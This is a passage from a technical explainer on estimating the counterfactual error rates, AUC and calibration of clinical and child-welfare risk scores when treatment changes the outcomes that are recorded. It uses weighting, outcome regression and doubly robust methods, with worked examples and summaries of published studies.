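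δ(x) = P(Y^0=1 | D=1, x) − P(Y^0=1 | D=0, x)

and the untreated risk of all patients with that information is

μ0(x) + π(x) × δ(x).

Ignorability means δ(x) is zero everywhere. A looser assumption is that the untreated risk of treated patients lies between two chosen multiples of μ0(x). The evaluator then finds the values of δ(x) within those limits that maximize or minimize each error rate.

Suppose again that severity is missing from the invented records, and that the evaluator assumes treated patients would, without treatment, have had one to two times the risk of untreated patients with the same flag status. Then f lies between 90 and 180 and u between 3.8 and 7.7, so the cFNR is between 19.3% and 29.9%. The true value, 31.8%, is outside this range because the limit of two was too low for unflagged patients. Among them, the treated had 5.2 times the untreated risk of the others (40% against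 7.7%). Raising the upper limit to 5.2 widens the range to 18.0% to 34.1%, which includes the true value. It is safer to set separate limits for flagged and unflagged patients, after asking doctors why they treat people whom the score did not flag.

The evaluator can also start from a conclusion and ask how much confounding would overturn it. Suppose the hospital wants to be sure that the score misses fewer than a third of the patients who would come to harm without treatment. Assume that the flagged patients who were treated had at least as high an untreated risk as the flagged patients who were not. The conclusion then holds as long as the unflagged patients who were treated had an untreated risk below 35%, about 4.5 times the risk of unflagged patients who were not treated. Doctors can judge whether the risk for such patients is plausibly below 35%, and here they might well say it is higher.

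Rambachan and colleagues call the point at which a finding disappears its "breakdown" level. They calculated one for a credit score, using loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded confounders, the score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, so they worked out how much confounding would remove that gap. They prefer to set limits on outcomes because the main alternative, setting limits on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced past decisions, is hard to do when many people made those decisions.

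Sometimes the limits can be calculated from the data. An instrument is something that changes a patient's chance of treatment but is unrelated to Y^0, such as which doctor happens to be on duty. Suppose severe, flagged patients are equally likely to see a doctor who treats 60% of them or one who treats 90%. Of the first doctor's patients, 24% go untreated and have the event, and 16% go untreated and stay well. If none of this doctor's patients were treated, between 24% and 84% would therefore have the event. The same range applies to the second doctor's patients because chance decides who sees which doctor. Pooling the two doctors' records would give a wider range, 15% to 90%.

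### Whether a treated patient has a definite Y^0

Some statisticians object to the idea of Y^0. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test assumptions about it, and that researchers can study treatment effects without such outcomes. Part of the worry is about determinism, as the philosopher Hanti Lin explains in a set of slides. If the world is partly random, the pneumonia patient could have either died or recovered without treatment, so there is no single outcome that the patient would have had. The opposite view, which philosophers call Conditional Excluded Middle, holds that either the patient would have died or the patient would not have. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, first defends this principle on the grounds that a successful science relies on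 it, then challenges that defence with a revised version of the potential-outcome framework.

The counterfactual error rates are the same whether or not each patient has a definite Y^0, because the last line of the proof uses only the untreated risk μ0. For example, the 150 treated patients with severe disease and a flag had an untreated risk of 60%. If each of them has a definite Y^0, it equals 1 for about 90 of them. If the outcome is a matter of chance, no patient has a definite Y^0, but a hospital that left 150 such patients untreated would still expect about 90 events. The calculation uses 90 in both cases. The cFPR can therefore be read as the false positive rate that the hospital would expect to record if it treated nobody.

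Dawid's own approach allows a quantity of this kind. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) distinguishes between a regime in which doctors choose the treatment and regimes in which someone imposes or withholds it. Choosing between treatments requires only the outcome probabilities under each. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) shows that a slightly reformulated version of this theory corresponds exactly to one kind of potential-outcome model. Dawid's approach does without counterfactuals but still needs ignorability. Dawid has to assume that what happens to patients whom doctors chose not to treat is a guide to what would happen if nobody received treatment, and concedes that the simplest assumption of this kind is often hard to justify.

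The objection is stronger against methods that combine Y^0 and Y^1 for the same patient, as the triage score does. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called one such proposal for treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that decisions based on both potential outcomes can be coherent, and that statisticians should not tell people what to value. Little of this dispute affects the error rates, which do not depend on Y^1.

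On either view, no one can know whether the model was wrong about a particular treated patient. An evaluator can estimate that about 90 of those 150 flags were correct but cannot identify which ones. If Dawid is right about chance, there may be no fact about which flags were correct.

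## Calculating counterfactual error rates

Once an evaluator accepts the three assumptions, calculating the cFPR and cFNR from hospital records takes five steps:

1. Choose test patients whose data did not go into building the score, and work out which of them it flags.
2. From the test patients' records, estimate the propensity score π and the outcome model μ0.
3. Check that there are enough untreated patients of every kind.
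4. Calculate the two error rates.
5. Calculate confidence intervals.

The first step matters because a score usually looks too accurate on the patients used to fit it. Boyer and colleagues point out that a hospital evaluating a finished score from elsewhere does not need to split its data, since none of its patients were used to fit the score. In the second step, the evaluator should not reuse a model of treatment decisions from the development data because, as Keogh and Van Geloven warn, doctors in the two datasets may choose patients for treatment differently.

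There are three common ways to do the fourth step. Outcome regression uses only μ0, inverse probability weighting uses only π, and doubly robust estimation uses both. To get the rates for one patient group, the evaluator includes only that group's patients in the sums.

### Outcome regression

The evaluator fits a model to the untreated patients, uses it to predict everyone's untreated risk, and adds up the predictions:

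cFNR = Σ (1 − S) × μ0 / Σ μ0

cFPR = Σ S × (1 − μ0) / Σ (1 − μ0)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all test patients, treated and untreated. With the correct μ0 for the invented hospital, these formulas give the true rates of 31.8% and 19.2%, as shown earlier.

Real patients differ in too many ways to sort into four rows, so the evaluator needs a regression or a machine-learning model to estimate μ0, and that model can be wrong. Suppose it estimates the untreated risk of severe, flagged patients as 50% instead of 60%. The evaluator then infers that 100 of them, instead of 120, would have had the event without treatment. The cFNR becomes 70 out of 200, or 35.0%, and the cFPR becomes 170 out of 800, or 21.3%.

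### Inverse probability weighting

Weighting uses the recorded outcomes of untreated patients and makes each of them stand in for similar patients who received treatment. Doctors treat three-quarters of severe, flagged patients, so each untreated one has to represent four. In general the weight is w = 1 / (1 − π), and the formulas that Wastvedt and colleagues use are

cFNR = Σ (1 − D) × (1 − S) × Y × w / Σ (1 − D) × Y × w

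cFPR = Σ (1 − D) × S × (1 − Y) × w / Σ (1 − D) × (1 − Y) × w

The factor 1 − D removes treated patients from the sums.

| Patients | π | Weight | Untreated events | Weighted | Untreated non-events | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, flagged | 0.75 | 4 | 30 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| Severe, not flagged | 0.50 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Mild, flagged | 0.50 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| Mild, not flagged | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 570 | 570 |
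| All | | | 95 | 220 | 655 | 780 |

The cFNR is (40 + 30) / 220, or 31.8%, and the cFPR is (80 + 70) / 780, or 19.2%. Without weights, the corresponding rates for the same 750 untreated patients were 52.6% and 8.4%.

Weighting gives the wrong error rates if π is wrong. If the evaluator's model estimates that severe, flagged patients have a 50% chance of treatment instead of 75%, their weight falls from 4 to 2. The estimated cFNR is then 70 out of 160, or 43.8%, and the estimated cFPR is 110 out of 740, or 14.9%.

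### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction for each patient and corrects it using the untreated patients' recorded outcomes. Mishler and colleagues define

φ = (1 − D) × (Y − μ0) / (1 − π) + μ0

and put φ in the place of μ0 in the outcome-regression formulas:

cFNR = Σ (1 − S) × φ / Σ φ

cFPR = Σ S × (1 − φ) / Σ (1 − φ)

For a treated patient, φ is the predicted risk, μ0. For an untreated patient, φ is μ0 plus the patient's weight times the prediction error, Y − μ0.

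Suppose again that the outcome model wrongly gives severe, flagged patients a risk of 0.5, but that π is right.

| Severe, flagged patients | Number | φ for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 150 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Untreated, had the event | 30 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Untreated, no event | 20 | −1.5 | −30 |
| All | 200 | | 120 |

The predictions alone add up to 100 events. Among the 50 untreated patients, the model predicted 25 events and 30 happened, so it was 5 short. Each of these patients represents four patients, so the correction adds 20 events, which gives the true total of 120.

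### Why one correct model is enough

If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero among untreated patients with the same covariates. They still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weights, so a wrong propensity model doesn't bias the estimate. If the propensity model is right, the weighted average of the errors among untreated patients estimates the outcome model's average error across all patients, and adding it to the outcome model's estimate removes the bias.

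Let μ̂0 and π̂ be the evaluator's estimates and μ0 and π the true values. For any kind of patient, the average error in φ is

(μ0 − μ̂0) × (π̂ − π) / (1 − π̂)

This is zero if either estimate is correct. The table shows how many untreated events each method would infer among the 200 severe, flagged patients. The true number is 120.

| Estimates for severe, flagged patients | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
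|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| μ̂0 = 0.5, π̂ correct | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| μ̂0 correct, π̂ = 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| μ̂0 = 0.5, π̂ = 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 110 |
| μ̂0 = 0.5, π̂ = 0.9 | 100 | 300 | 150 |

When both estimates are wrong, the doubly robust answer can be better than the other two, as in the fourth row, or worse than outcome regression, as in the fifth. In the fifth row, a weight of 10 instead of the correct 4 turns a shortfall of 20 events into an excess of 30.

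Because the two errors multiply, the doubly robust estimator can also be accurate when its models' errors shrink slowly as the number of patients grows. With n patients, the chance error in a simple average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error of a flexible machine-learning model usually shrinks more slowly, perhaps in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 patients, these are 0.01 and 0.1. Outcome regression leaves an error of the larger size, but the doubly robust estimator leaves the product of two such errors, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is no larger than ordinary chance error. Mishler and colleagues proved this and checked it in simulations with up to 20,000 people, deliberately adding errors of the larger size to both models. Only the doubly robust results approached the truth at the faster rate.

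### Cross-fitting

This result requires that the models be tested on different patients from those they were fitted to. Otherwise, a very flexible outcome model could memorise the outcome of every untreated patient. Its prediction errors for those patients would all be zero, and so would the correction in φ. The correction would then miss any errors in the model's predictions for treated patients, which may be badly wrong.

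Cross-fitting avoids this. With the 1,000 invented patients, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the patients at random into five groups of 200.
2. Fit the models for π and μ0 to four of the groups.
3. Use them to calculate φ, and from it the error rates, for the 200 patients in the fifth group.
4. Repeat until each group has been the one left out, and average the five results.

Cross-fitting computes each patient's φ from models fitted without that patient's outcome, while still using every patient in the final estimate. Mishler and colleagues used five groups for COMPAS, with random forests estimating both π and μ0. Evaluators can skip cross-fitting if they use only ordinary logistic regressions with a modest number of variables, because such models are too inflexible to overfit to individual patients.

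In small datasets, the groups can have very few untreated events. Adding the numerators and denominators across all five groups before dividing is then more stable than averaging five separate rates.

### The case for weighting alone

Mishler and colleagues recommend doubly robust estimation, but Wastvedt and colleagues use weighting as their main method for clinical scores. They argue that hospitals often know how treatment decisions are made, since doctors base them on well-known combinations of variables, while outcomes depend on complicated biology and are harder to model. If the outcome model is wrong, a doubly robust estimate depends on the propensity model being correct, just as a weighted estimate does. Weighting is also less work, because the evaluator needs only one model and can reuse the weights for another outcome, such as readmission instead of death.

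Boyer and colleagues ran a simulation 10,000 times, each time evaluating a model on 500 patients, of whom a little over half received treatment on average. They estimated what the model's AUC would be if nobody received treatment. The true value was 0.784, while scoring the model against the recorded outcomes gave 0.742.

| | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
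| Propensity model wrong | 0.783 | 0.762 | 0.782 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.783 |

In this simulation, when both models were right, the weighted estimates varied about 64% more from run to run than those from outcome regression, and the doubly robust ones about 55% more. When the outcome model was wrong, adding it to the weights reduced precision only slightly, with the doubly robust AUC estimates varying about 5% more than the weighted ones. When both models were wrong, every method was biased. With flexible curves in place of the fixed formulas for both models, the doubly robust estimate averaged 0.784.

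The argument for weighting also depends on a fairly simple model being able to describe how doctors choose treatment. Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that weighting with a flexible machine-learning model for π lacks the theoretical guarantees of the doubly robust method. In a simulation, a misspecified propensity model biased their own estimator's error rates for individual patient groups.

Weighting alone is reasonable when doctors follow a written protocol and the records contain everything the protocol uses. It may also be the better choice when the outcome is too rare to fit an outcome model. Otherwise, doubly robust estimation is the safer default.

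### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

Wastvedt and colleagues also object that a doubly robust cFPR can fall below 0 or above 1. This can happen because φ is not itself a probability. In the example above, φ was 2.5 for some patients and −1.5 for others.

These values average out in large samples, but not always in small ones. Suppose the invented hospital has a group of 28 patients, 8 severe and flagged and 20 mild and unflagged. Doctors treat 5 of the 8, and the other 3 all have the event. With the correct values of μ0 and π for the hospital as a whole, φ is 0.6 for each of the 5 treated patients and 2.2 for each of the other 3, a total of 9.6 events among 8 people. That leaves −1.6 non-events. If 19 of the 20 mild patients stay well, the cFPR is −1.6 / 17.4, or −9%. The cFNR can also become negative if too many of the untreated, unflagged patients stay well.

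A weighted estimate always falls between 0% and 100%, because its sums contain no negative terms and every term in the numerator is also in the denominator. In the group of 28, weighting gives a cFPR of 0%, which is possible but unreliable because it comes from three untreated patients with flags.

Wastvedt and colleagues also describe a constrained doubly robust version, which uses the weights w to fit the outcome model to the untreated patients. In a weighted logistic regression that includes the flag, the weighted prediction errors add up to zero among flagged patients and among unflagged ones. The correction in φ therefore disappears from the sums, leaving only predicted risks, which are always between 0 and 1.

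The invented hospital shows that this version is still doubly robust. Suppose the outcome model uses the flag but not severity. Fitted without weights, it predicts 45% for flagged patients and 7.7% for the rest, which gives a cFNR of 28.5%. Fitted with the weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, it predicts 150 / 300 = 50% and 70 / 700 = 10%. The model is still wrong about individual patients, but the weights have corrected its totals to 150 events among flagged patients and 70 among the rest, so the cFNR is 70 / 220 = 31.8%.

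An evaluator who compares patient groups needs a term in the model for every combination of flag and group. It is also best to use the same fitted model in the numerator and the denominator. The published formulas use a second model, without the flag, in the denominator, so the result is not strictly guaranteed to be below 100%.

### Extreme weights, poor balance and empty cells

Suppose the invented hospital had treated 196 of its 200 severe, flagged patients. Each of the 4 untreated patients would have a weight of 50. If 2 of them had the event, the evaluator would infer 100 events among the 200 patients and a cFNR of 70 out of 200 events, or 35%. If 3 had it, the cFNR would be 70 out of 250, or 28%, so one patient's outcome would change the result by 7 percentage points.

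The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common summary of this problem. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision. In the original example, the 100 untreated flagged patients have an effective sample size of 90. With only 4 untreated severe patients, the remaining 54 untreated flagged patients have an effective sample size of about 9.

Plotting π separately for treated and untreated patients shows where such weights will arise. If the treated patients' values extend well beyond those of the untreated, the two groups overlap little, and estimates for patients at that end depend on a few people or on extrapolation.

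The evaluator should also check balance, which means that the weighted untreated patients resemble the whole test population. In the invented hospital, 30% of all patients are severe cases, but only 13% of untreated patients are. The correct weights raise the untreated share to 30%. If the propensity model leaves out severity, the weights raise that share only to 20%, so the evaluator can see that something is wrong. The evaluator can check balance only on characteristics in the records.

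A propensity model that predicts treatment more accurately is not always better for estimating counterfactual error rates. When Wastvedt and colleagues evaluated a COVID-19 model, they tried a random forest and an ordinary regression as propensity models. They chose the regression because it gave better overlap and made the weighted untreated patients more like the full population.

The weighted formulas need at least one untreated patient in each combination of flag and outcome, which small groups may not have. If a group has no untreated, unflagged patients who had the event, its estimated cFNR is exactly 0%, even if the score misses many treated patients who would have had the event without treatment.

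### Trimming and capping

Evaluators often respond to extreme weights by trimming, which means removing patients whose π exceeds some limit. The error rates then describe only the patients who remain. Mishler and colleagues set the limit at 99% for their child-welfare calls. Wastvedt and colleagues set it at 70%, reasoning that the patients above it would very probably receive treatment whatever the score predicted. This removed only 19 of their 3,519 patients.

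The reasoning for trimming is stronger at a limit of 99% than at 70%, where nearly a third of patients may go untreated. In the invented hospital, a limit of 70% would remove all 200 severe, flagged patients, whose π is 75%. As calculated earlier, removing them raises the cFNR from 31.8% to 70%. Their weight of 4 is not extreme and 50 of them are untreated, so there is no good reason to trim them. An evaluator who does trim should report how many patients they removed, what those patients were like and how much the rates changed.

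The alternative is to cap the weights, which keeps every patient in the analysis but makes π deliberately wrong for some of them. With a cap of 2, the weighted cFNR in the invented hospital rises from 31.8% to 43.8%, because the severe, flagged patients no longer count fully. The doubly robust estimate stays at 31.8% if the outcome model is right, but the evaluator now relies mostly on that model for patients whose weights were capped.

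### Confidence intervals

For the doubly robust estimates, Mishler and colleagues derive intervals from each patient's contribution to the error rate. For the cFNR and cFPR the contributions are

h = φ × (1 − S − cFNR) / (average of φ)

g = (1 − φ) × (S − cFPR) / (average of 1 − φ)

The standard error is the standard deviation of h or g across patients, divided by √n, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (The published version of the paper has S where the first formula needs 1 − S, and a variance where the interval needs a standard deviation.)

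With the correct μ0 and π, the invented hospital's cFNR is 31.8% (interval 24.1% to 39.6%) and its cFPR is 19.2% (interval 15.4% to 23.0%). If nobody had received treatment and the evaluator could count errors directly, the cFNR interval would be 25.7% to 38.0%. Inferring the outcomes of 250 treated patients makes that interval about a quarter wider. These intervals account only for chance error, and a missing confounder can put the true rate well outside them.

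An interval of this kind can include impossible values when the error rate is near 0% or 100%. Mishler and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting back. For the error rates of two groups, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 89% to 100% of runs with samples of up to 5,000. With samples of 20,000, coverage was about right in one group but only 57% for the cFPR and 71% for the cFNR in the other. The researchers point out that the coverage guarantee holds only as samples become very large, but this does not explain why coverage was worst in the largest samples. Larger samples give narrower intervals, so a small bias left over from the models may have been enough to make the intervals miss the true value.

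The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for weighting. The evaluator resamples patients with replacement from the test data, refits the models, recalculates the rates, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Intervals for summaries of the differences between groups need a modified bootstrap.

### AUC and calibration without treatment

An evaluator can judge the risk score without choosing a cutoff by adapting the AUC and calibration to untreated outcomes in the same way.

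The counterfactual AUC is the chance that a random patient with Y^0 = 1 has a higher score than a random patient with Y^0 = 0. To estimate it by weighting, the evaluator pairs each untreated patient who had the event with each untreated patient who did not, and weights each pair by the product of the two patients' weights. The estimate is the weighted share of pairs in which the patient with the event had the higher score, with ties counting as half.

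Suppose the invented score ranks severe flagged patients highest, followed by mild flagged, severe unflagged and mild unflagged patients, and gives everyone in a group the same score. Its true counterfactual AUC is 0.82. The AUC estimate is 0.70 using the recorded outcomes of all patients, 0.79 using those of untreated patients alone, and 0.82 using the weighted pairs.

Counterfactual calibration compares predicted risk with the share of patients who would have the event without treatment. If the score predicts an average of 50% for flagged patients and 10% for the others, it is perfectly calibrated for these two groups, but only the weighted figures show this.

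| | Predicted | Recorded, all patients | Recorded, untreated only | Untreated, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 22% | 45% | 50% |
| Not flagged | 10% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10% |

Boyer and colleagues stress that estimates like these are valid even if the model under test is wrong. The evaluator treats its predictions as fixed numbers attached to patients and measures only how well they match Y^0. The evaluator's own models, for π or μ0, do have to be right. In the simulation above, the methods recovered the true AUC of the model under test even though that model had the wrong form.

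The researchers also applied the methods to a study of cardiovascular disease in six American communities, with 4,149 eligible participants. An ordinary risk model, built without accounting for who started statins, underestimated the ten-year risk that participants would have had without them. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.069 against recorded outcomes. For a population without statins, the estimated score was 0.086 using outcome regression, 0.090 using doubly robust estimation and 0.109 using weighting.

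All three should agree, apart from chance, if the models for treatment and outcome are both right. Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of them was probably wrong. This is a useful check for any evaluator, since calculating all three takes little extra work. On the AUC, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 from recorded outcomes. (The paper's text describes the corrected AUCs as lower, but its table shows them as higher.)

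### When treatment can start later

So far D has been a single decision, but a patient deciding about statins may start them in any of the next ten years, often because a later check-up showed that the risk had risen. Keogh and Van Geloven deal with this by censoring and weighting. The evaluator ignores everything recorded after a patient starts treatment, then weights the patients who remain untreated to represent similar patients whose follow-up was cut short.

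The weight at time t is one divided by the probability of having stayed untreated until then:

w(t) = 1 / [(1 − π_0) × (1 − π_1) × … × (1 − π_t)]

Here π_k is the chance of starting treatment at visit k, given the patient's records up to that visit and no treatment before it. If the chances at three visits are 20%, 25% and 50%, a patient who is still untreated afterwards has a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5), or about 3.3.

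Suppose 200 patients begin without treatment and 20 of them have the event in the first year. At a check-up after one year, 90 of the remaining 180 have high blood pressure. Doctors treat 60 of those 90 and nobody else. Without treatment, the risk in the second year is 40% for patients with high blood pressure and 10% for the others, so if nobody were treated, 20 + 36 + 9 = 65 of the 200 patients (32.5%) would have the event within two years.

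The evaluator sees 12 events among the 30 untreated patients with high blood pressure, and 9 among the 90 others. Each of the 30 has a weight of 3, because doctors treated two-thirds of patients like them. The weighted total is 20 + (3 × 12) + 9 = 65, which is correct. Keeping only the 140 patients who never started treatment gives 41 events, or 29.3%. This "subset approach" biases the rate downward by leaving out many patients whose risk had risen, and upward by keeping all 20 patients who had an event before doctors could offer treatment.

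A patient who has an event while untreated counts as Y^0 = 1, weighted as of the time of the event, and a patient who is untreated and well at the end of the period counts as Y^0 = 0, weighted as of that point. The evaluator calculates the cFNR by dividing the weighted number of unflagged events by the weighted number of all events, and the cFPR by dividing the weighted number of flagged non-events by the weighted number of all non-events. If some patients also leave the study for other reasons, the weights also account for the chance of remaining in it.

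Keogh and Van Geloven tested the method in simulations where they could generate the outcomes everyone would have had without treatment. The method gave the right calibration, c-index and AUC, and it detected models they had deliberately made inaccurate. The subset approach made a well-calibrated model of untreated risk look miscalibrated. When they broke one of the assumptions, the new method was also biased, but less than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

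They then applied it to 43,190 Americans who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. One model predicted the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years without a transplant. The average prediction was 54.1%, and the weighted number of events was 98% of the number predicted. The c-index was 0.75, so the model ranked patients' untreated risk fairly well, although it tended to underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones. A companion model of the risk after a transplant had a c-index of only 0.56.

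The method needs enough people who stay untreated for the whole period. At each visit more patients start treatment and the weights on those still untreated grow, so a ten-year period without a statin is harder to study than a two-year one. Boyer and colleagues warn that with many visits there may be too few untreated patients left, and that the evaluator must then rely on further modelling assumptions. Keogh and Van Geloven's version uses weighting alone, so a wrong model of who starts treatment biases the results. They name a doubly robust version as a priority for future work, but it would require modelling how each patient's health changes from visit to visit.

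## Testing whether the correction changes which model looks best

Evaluators often calculate error rates to choose between models, and a bias that affected every model equally would not change the choice. In the invented hospital, the rival score, which flags the 300 severe cases, has a lower cFNR and a lower cFPR than the original score. Both scores look worse than they are when measured against recorded outcomes, but the rival still ranks higher. If the doctors instead treated all 300 severe cases and nobody else, the original score would rank higher on recorded outcomes.

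| | Original score: FNR | Original score: FPR | Rival score: FNR | Rival score: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual rates | 31.8% | 19.2% | 27.3% | 17.9% |
| Recorded, 250 patients treated as before | 45.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 25.9% |
| Recorded, all severe cases treated | 41.3% | 27.1% | 65.2% | 29.5% |

In the last row, treatment prevents 128 events. The rival had flagged all 128 of those patients and the original only 96, so the rival loses more of its correct flags. It looks worse because it agrees more closely with the doctors about who is at risk. (An evaluator could not correct the rates in this case, because no severe patient goes untreated.)

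### Simulations in which the untreated outcome is known

Coston and colleagues tested whether the correction can reverse a ranking of models by simulating 100,000 cases with outcomes both with and without treatment. The event rate was 40% if nobody received treatment, 4% if everybody did, and 17% in the simulated records, where 55% of cases received it. They fitted two logistic regressions, an ordinary model using everyone's recorded outcomes and an untreated-risk model using only untreated cases.

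The ordinary model looked better when scored against recorded outcomes, but the untreated-risk model was better at predicting Y^0, the outcome without treatment. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the true results, while testing on untreated cases alone gave inaccurate curves.

The simulation's formulas show why the recorded outcomes were so misleading. Treatment removed nine-tenths of a case's risk, and riskier cases were more likely to receive it. In one half of the data, the chance of treatment equalled the untreated risk. A case with an untreated risk of 90% therefore had a 90% chance of a treatment that cut its risk to 9%, which gives a recorded risk of

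(10% × 90%) + (90% × 9%) = 17%.

For a case with an untreated risk of 20%, the same calculation gives 16%. A model that assigns these two cases nearly the same risk fits the records well, although one has a far higher untreated risk. Adding the treatment decision as an input to the ordinary model did not solve the problem.

This was an easy test for the doubly robust method because the models for π and μ0 had the right form and the data contained no hidden confounders.

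Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal with a numerical outcome. They simulated 1,000 people, about half of whom received a treatment that lowered the outcome by 3 units. They fitted models to a random half and tested them on the other half. Some models ignored treatment, and others used weighted data from untreated people to predict the outcome without treatment. The table gives the average squared error over 10,000 runs, so lower is better.

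| Model | Against recorded outcomes | Weighted estimate | True error without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right form, ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Right form, predicts untreated outcome | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong form, ignores treatment | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong form, predicts untreated outcome | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the 5.5 in the second row comes from treated people, for whom a correct prediction of the untreated outcome is 3 units too high. That is a squared error of 9, and since half the people received treatment, it adds 4.5 to the 1.0 that comes from random variation. (The results imply that this variation has a variance of 1, although the paper's formula makes it larger for some people than for others.) The last two rows show that the weighted estimate also identifies the better model when neither has the right form.

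Evaluating a model only on patients who stayed untreated can make it look better or worse than it is. Keogh and Van Geloven used a scaled Brier score, which is above zero if a model predicts better than giving everyone the average risk. In their simulations of patients who could start treatment at any visit, this shortcut gave a score below zero to an accurate model of untreated risk and a score above zero to a model that overestimated risk. The true scores and the weighted estimates both had the opposite signs.

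### Child-welfare calls

Coston and colleagues took their real data from child welfare, not medicine. The data cover more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, with over 1,000 pieces of information about each. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. The researchers again trained an ordinary model and an untreated-risk model, this time with random forests.

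Which model looked better depended on the evaluation. On the recorded outcomes of all calls, the ordinary model looked better, and the untreated-risk model seemed to overestimate risk. On uninvestigated calls alone, the two performed about equally well. In the doubly robust evaluation, the untreated-risk model ranked cases better and was better calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated risk. The ordinary model's ranking was also worse in this evaluation than among uninvestigated calls alone, which suggests that it did poorly on the families the agency investigated.

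Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues looked for outside evidence. After an investigation, social workers decide whether to offer the family services and whether to place the child outside the home. If the workers judge risk well, predicted risk should be lowest for uninvestigated cases and highest for placed children. The untreated-risk model's predictions followed this order. The ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk in the uninvestigated group than in any other.

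They also compared how many of the cases that ended in placement each model would have flagged. The agency investigated about half of all calls. If each model also flagged half of all calls, the untreated-risk model would catch 73% of these cases and the ordinary model about 50%, no more than flagging calls at random. For predicting placement, the untreated-risk model had an AUC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.63) and the ordinary model 0.48 (0.46 to 0.49), slightly worse than chance.

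These checks do not use the estimates of π and μ0, so they are useful separate evidence that the ordinary model misses high-risk families. But social workers decide on a placement after an investigation, so a placement does not show what would have happened without one. The checks therefore measure how closely each model's predictions match the workers' decisions. If the workers overestimate the danger in some families, a model that also overestimates it will score well. The checks also cannot show whether a model's predicted probabilities are right or what its cFNR and cFPR are.

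A hospital could similarly check whether patients whom doctors later moved to intensive care had high predicted untreated risks. The check would be informative only if the doctors had not seen the predictions.

### Statins in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis

Boyer and colleagues analysed cardiovascular data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). They compared an ordinary ten-year risk model with a "statin-naive" model, which used censoring and weighting to estimate the risk without statins. Both models used the same predictors, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol.

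They fitted both models to half of the eligible participants and tested them on the other half.

| Evaluation | Brier score: ordinary | Brier score: statin-naive | AUC: ordinary | AUC: statin-naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Outcome regression | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

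The ordinary model scores better on recorded outcomes, and the statin-naive model scores better in all three corrected evaluations. The simulations showed the same pattern, but the differences here are small. In the doubly robust evaluation, the two Brier scores differ by 0.003 and have standard errors of 0.005 and 0.006. The AUCs differ by 0.011, and each has a standard error of 0.023. The researchers tested both models on the same people, so the estimated difference between the scores may be more precise than either score, but they do not report its standard error.

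The corrected evaluations may also favour the statin-naive model. Its developers built it using a model of who starts statins, and the weighted and doubly robust evaluations also use one. If both leave out the same confounder, the resulting error in the statin-naive model could improve its score. Outcome regression, which does not model who starts statins, gives the statin-naive model the smallest advantage, with Brier scores only 0.001 apart.

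The choice of model matters more for how many people are recommended statins. *New approaches to factual and counterfactual prediction modeling* (Boyer, 2023), a doctoral thesis that uses the same study, compares the proportions of people above common treatment thresholds. At a threshold of 7.5%, 53% of people qualified for statins under a statin-naive model and 48% under the ordinary one. With the ordinary model, about 50 in every 1,000 people screened would therefore miss a recommendation, rising to nearly 60 at a threshold of 10%.

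The ordinary model gives lower risks because about 40% of participants had started statins by the end of ten years. Their average LDL cholesterol was 135 mg/dL, compared with 120 for people who did not start, and 62% of them took blood pressure drugs, compared with 35%. Statins prevented some of their heart attacks and strokes, which made these risk factors look less dangerous. In the ordinary model, taking blood pressure drugs multiplied the event rate by 1.35, and diabetes multiplied it by 1.28. In the weighted statin-naive model, the figures were 1.57 and 1.52.

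Boyer also looked for signs of serious confounding by estimating the effect of statins from the same data. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.79, close to the 0.75 found in randomised trials. This is reassuring, but the predictions for some kinds of patient could still be biased if the errors cancel out in the average effect.

The 5-point gap is a difference in the share of people flagged, not in error rates. Whether the additional 50 people should take statins depends on whether the statin-naive probabilities are more accurate. The calibration curves in the later paper by Boyer and colleagues suggest they are.

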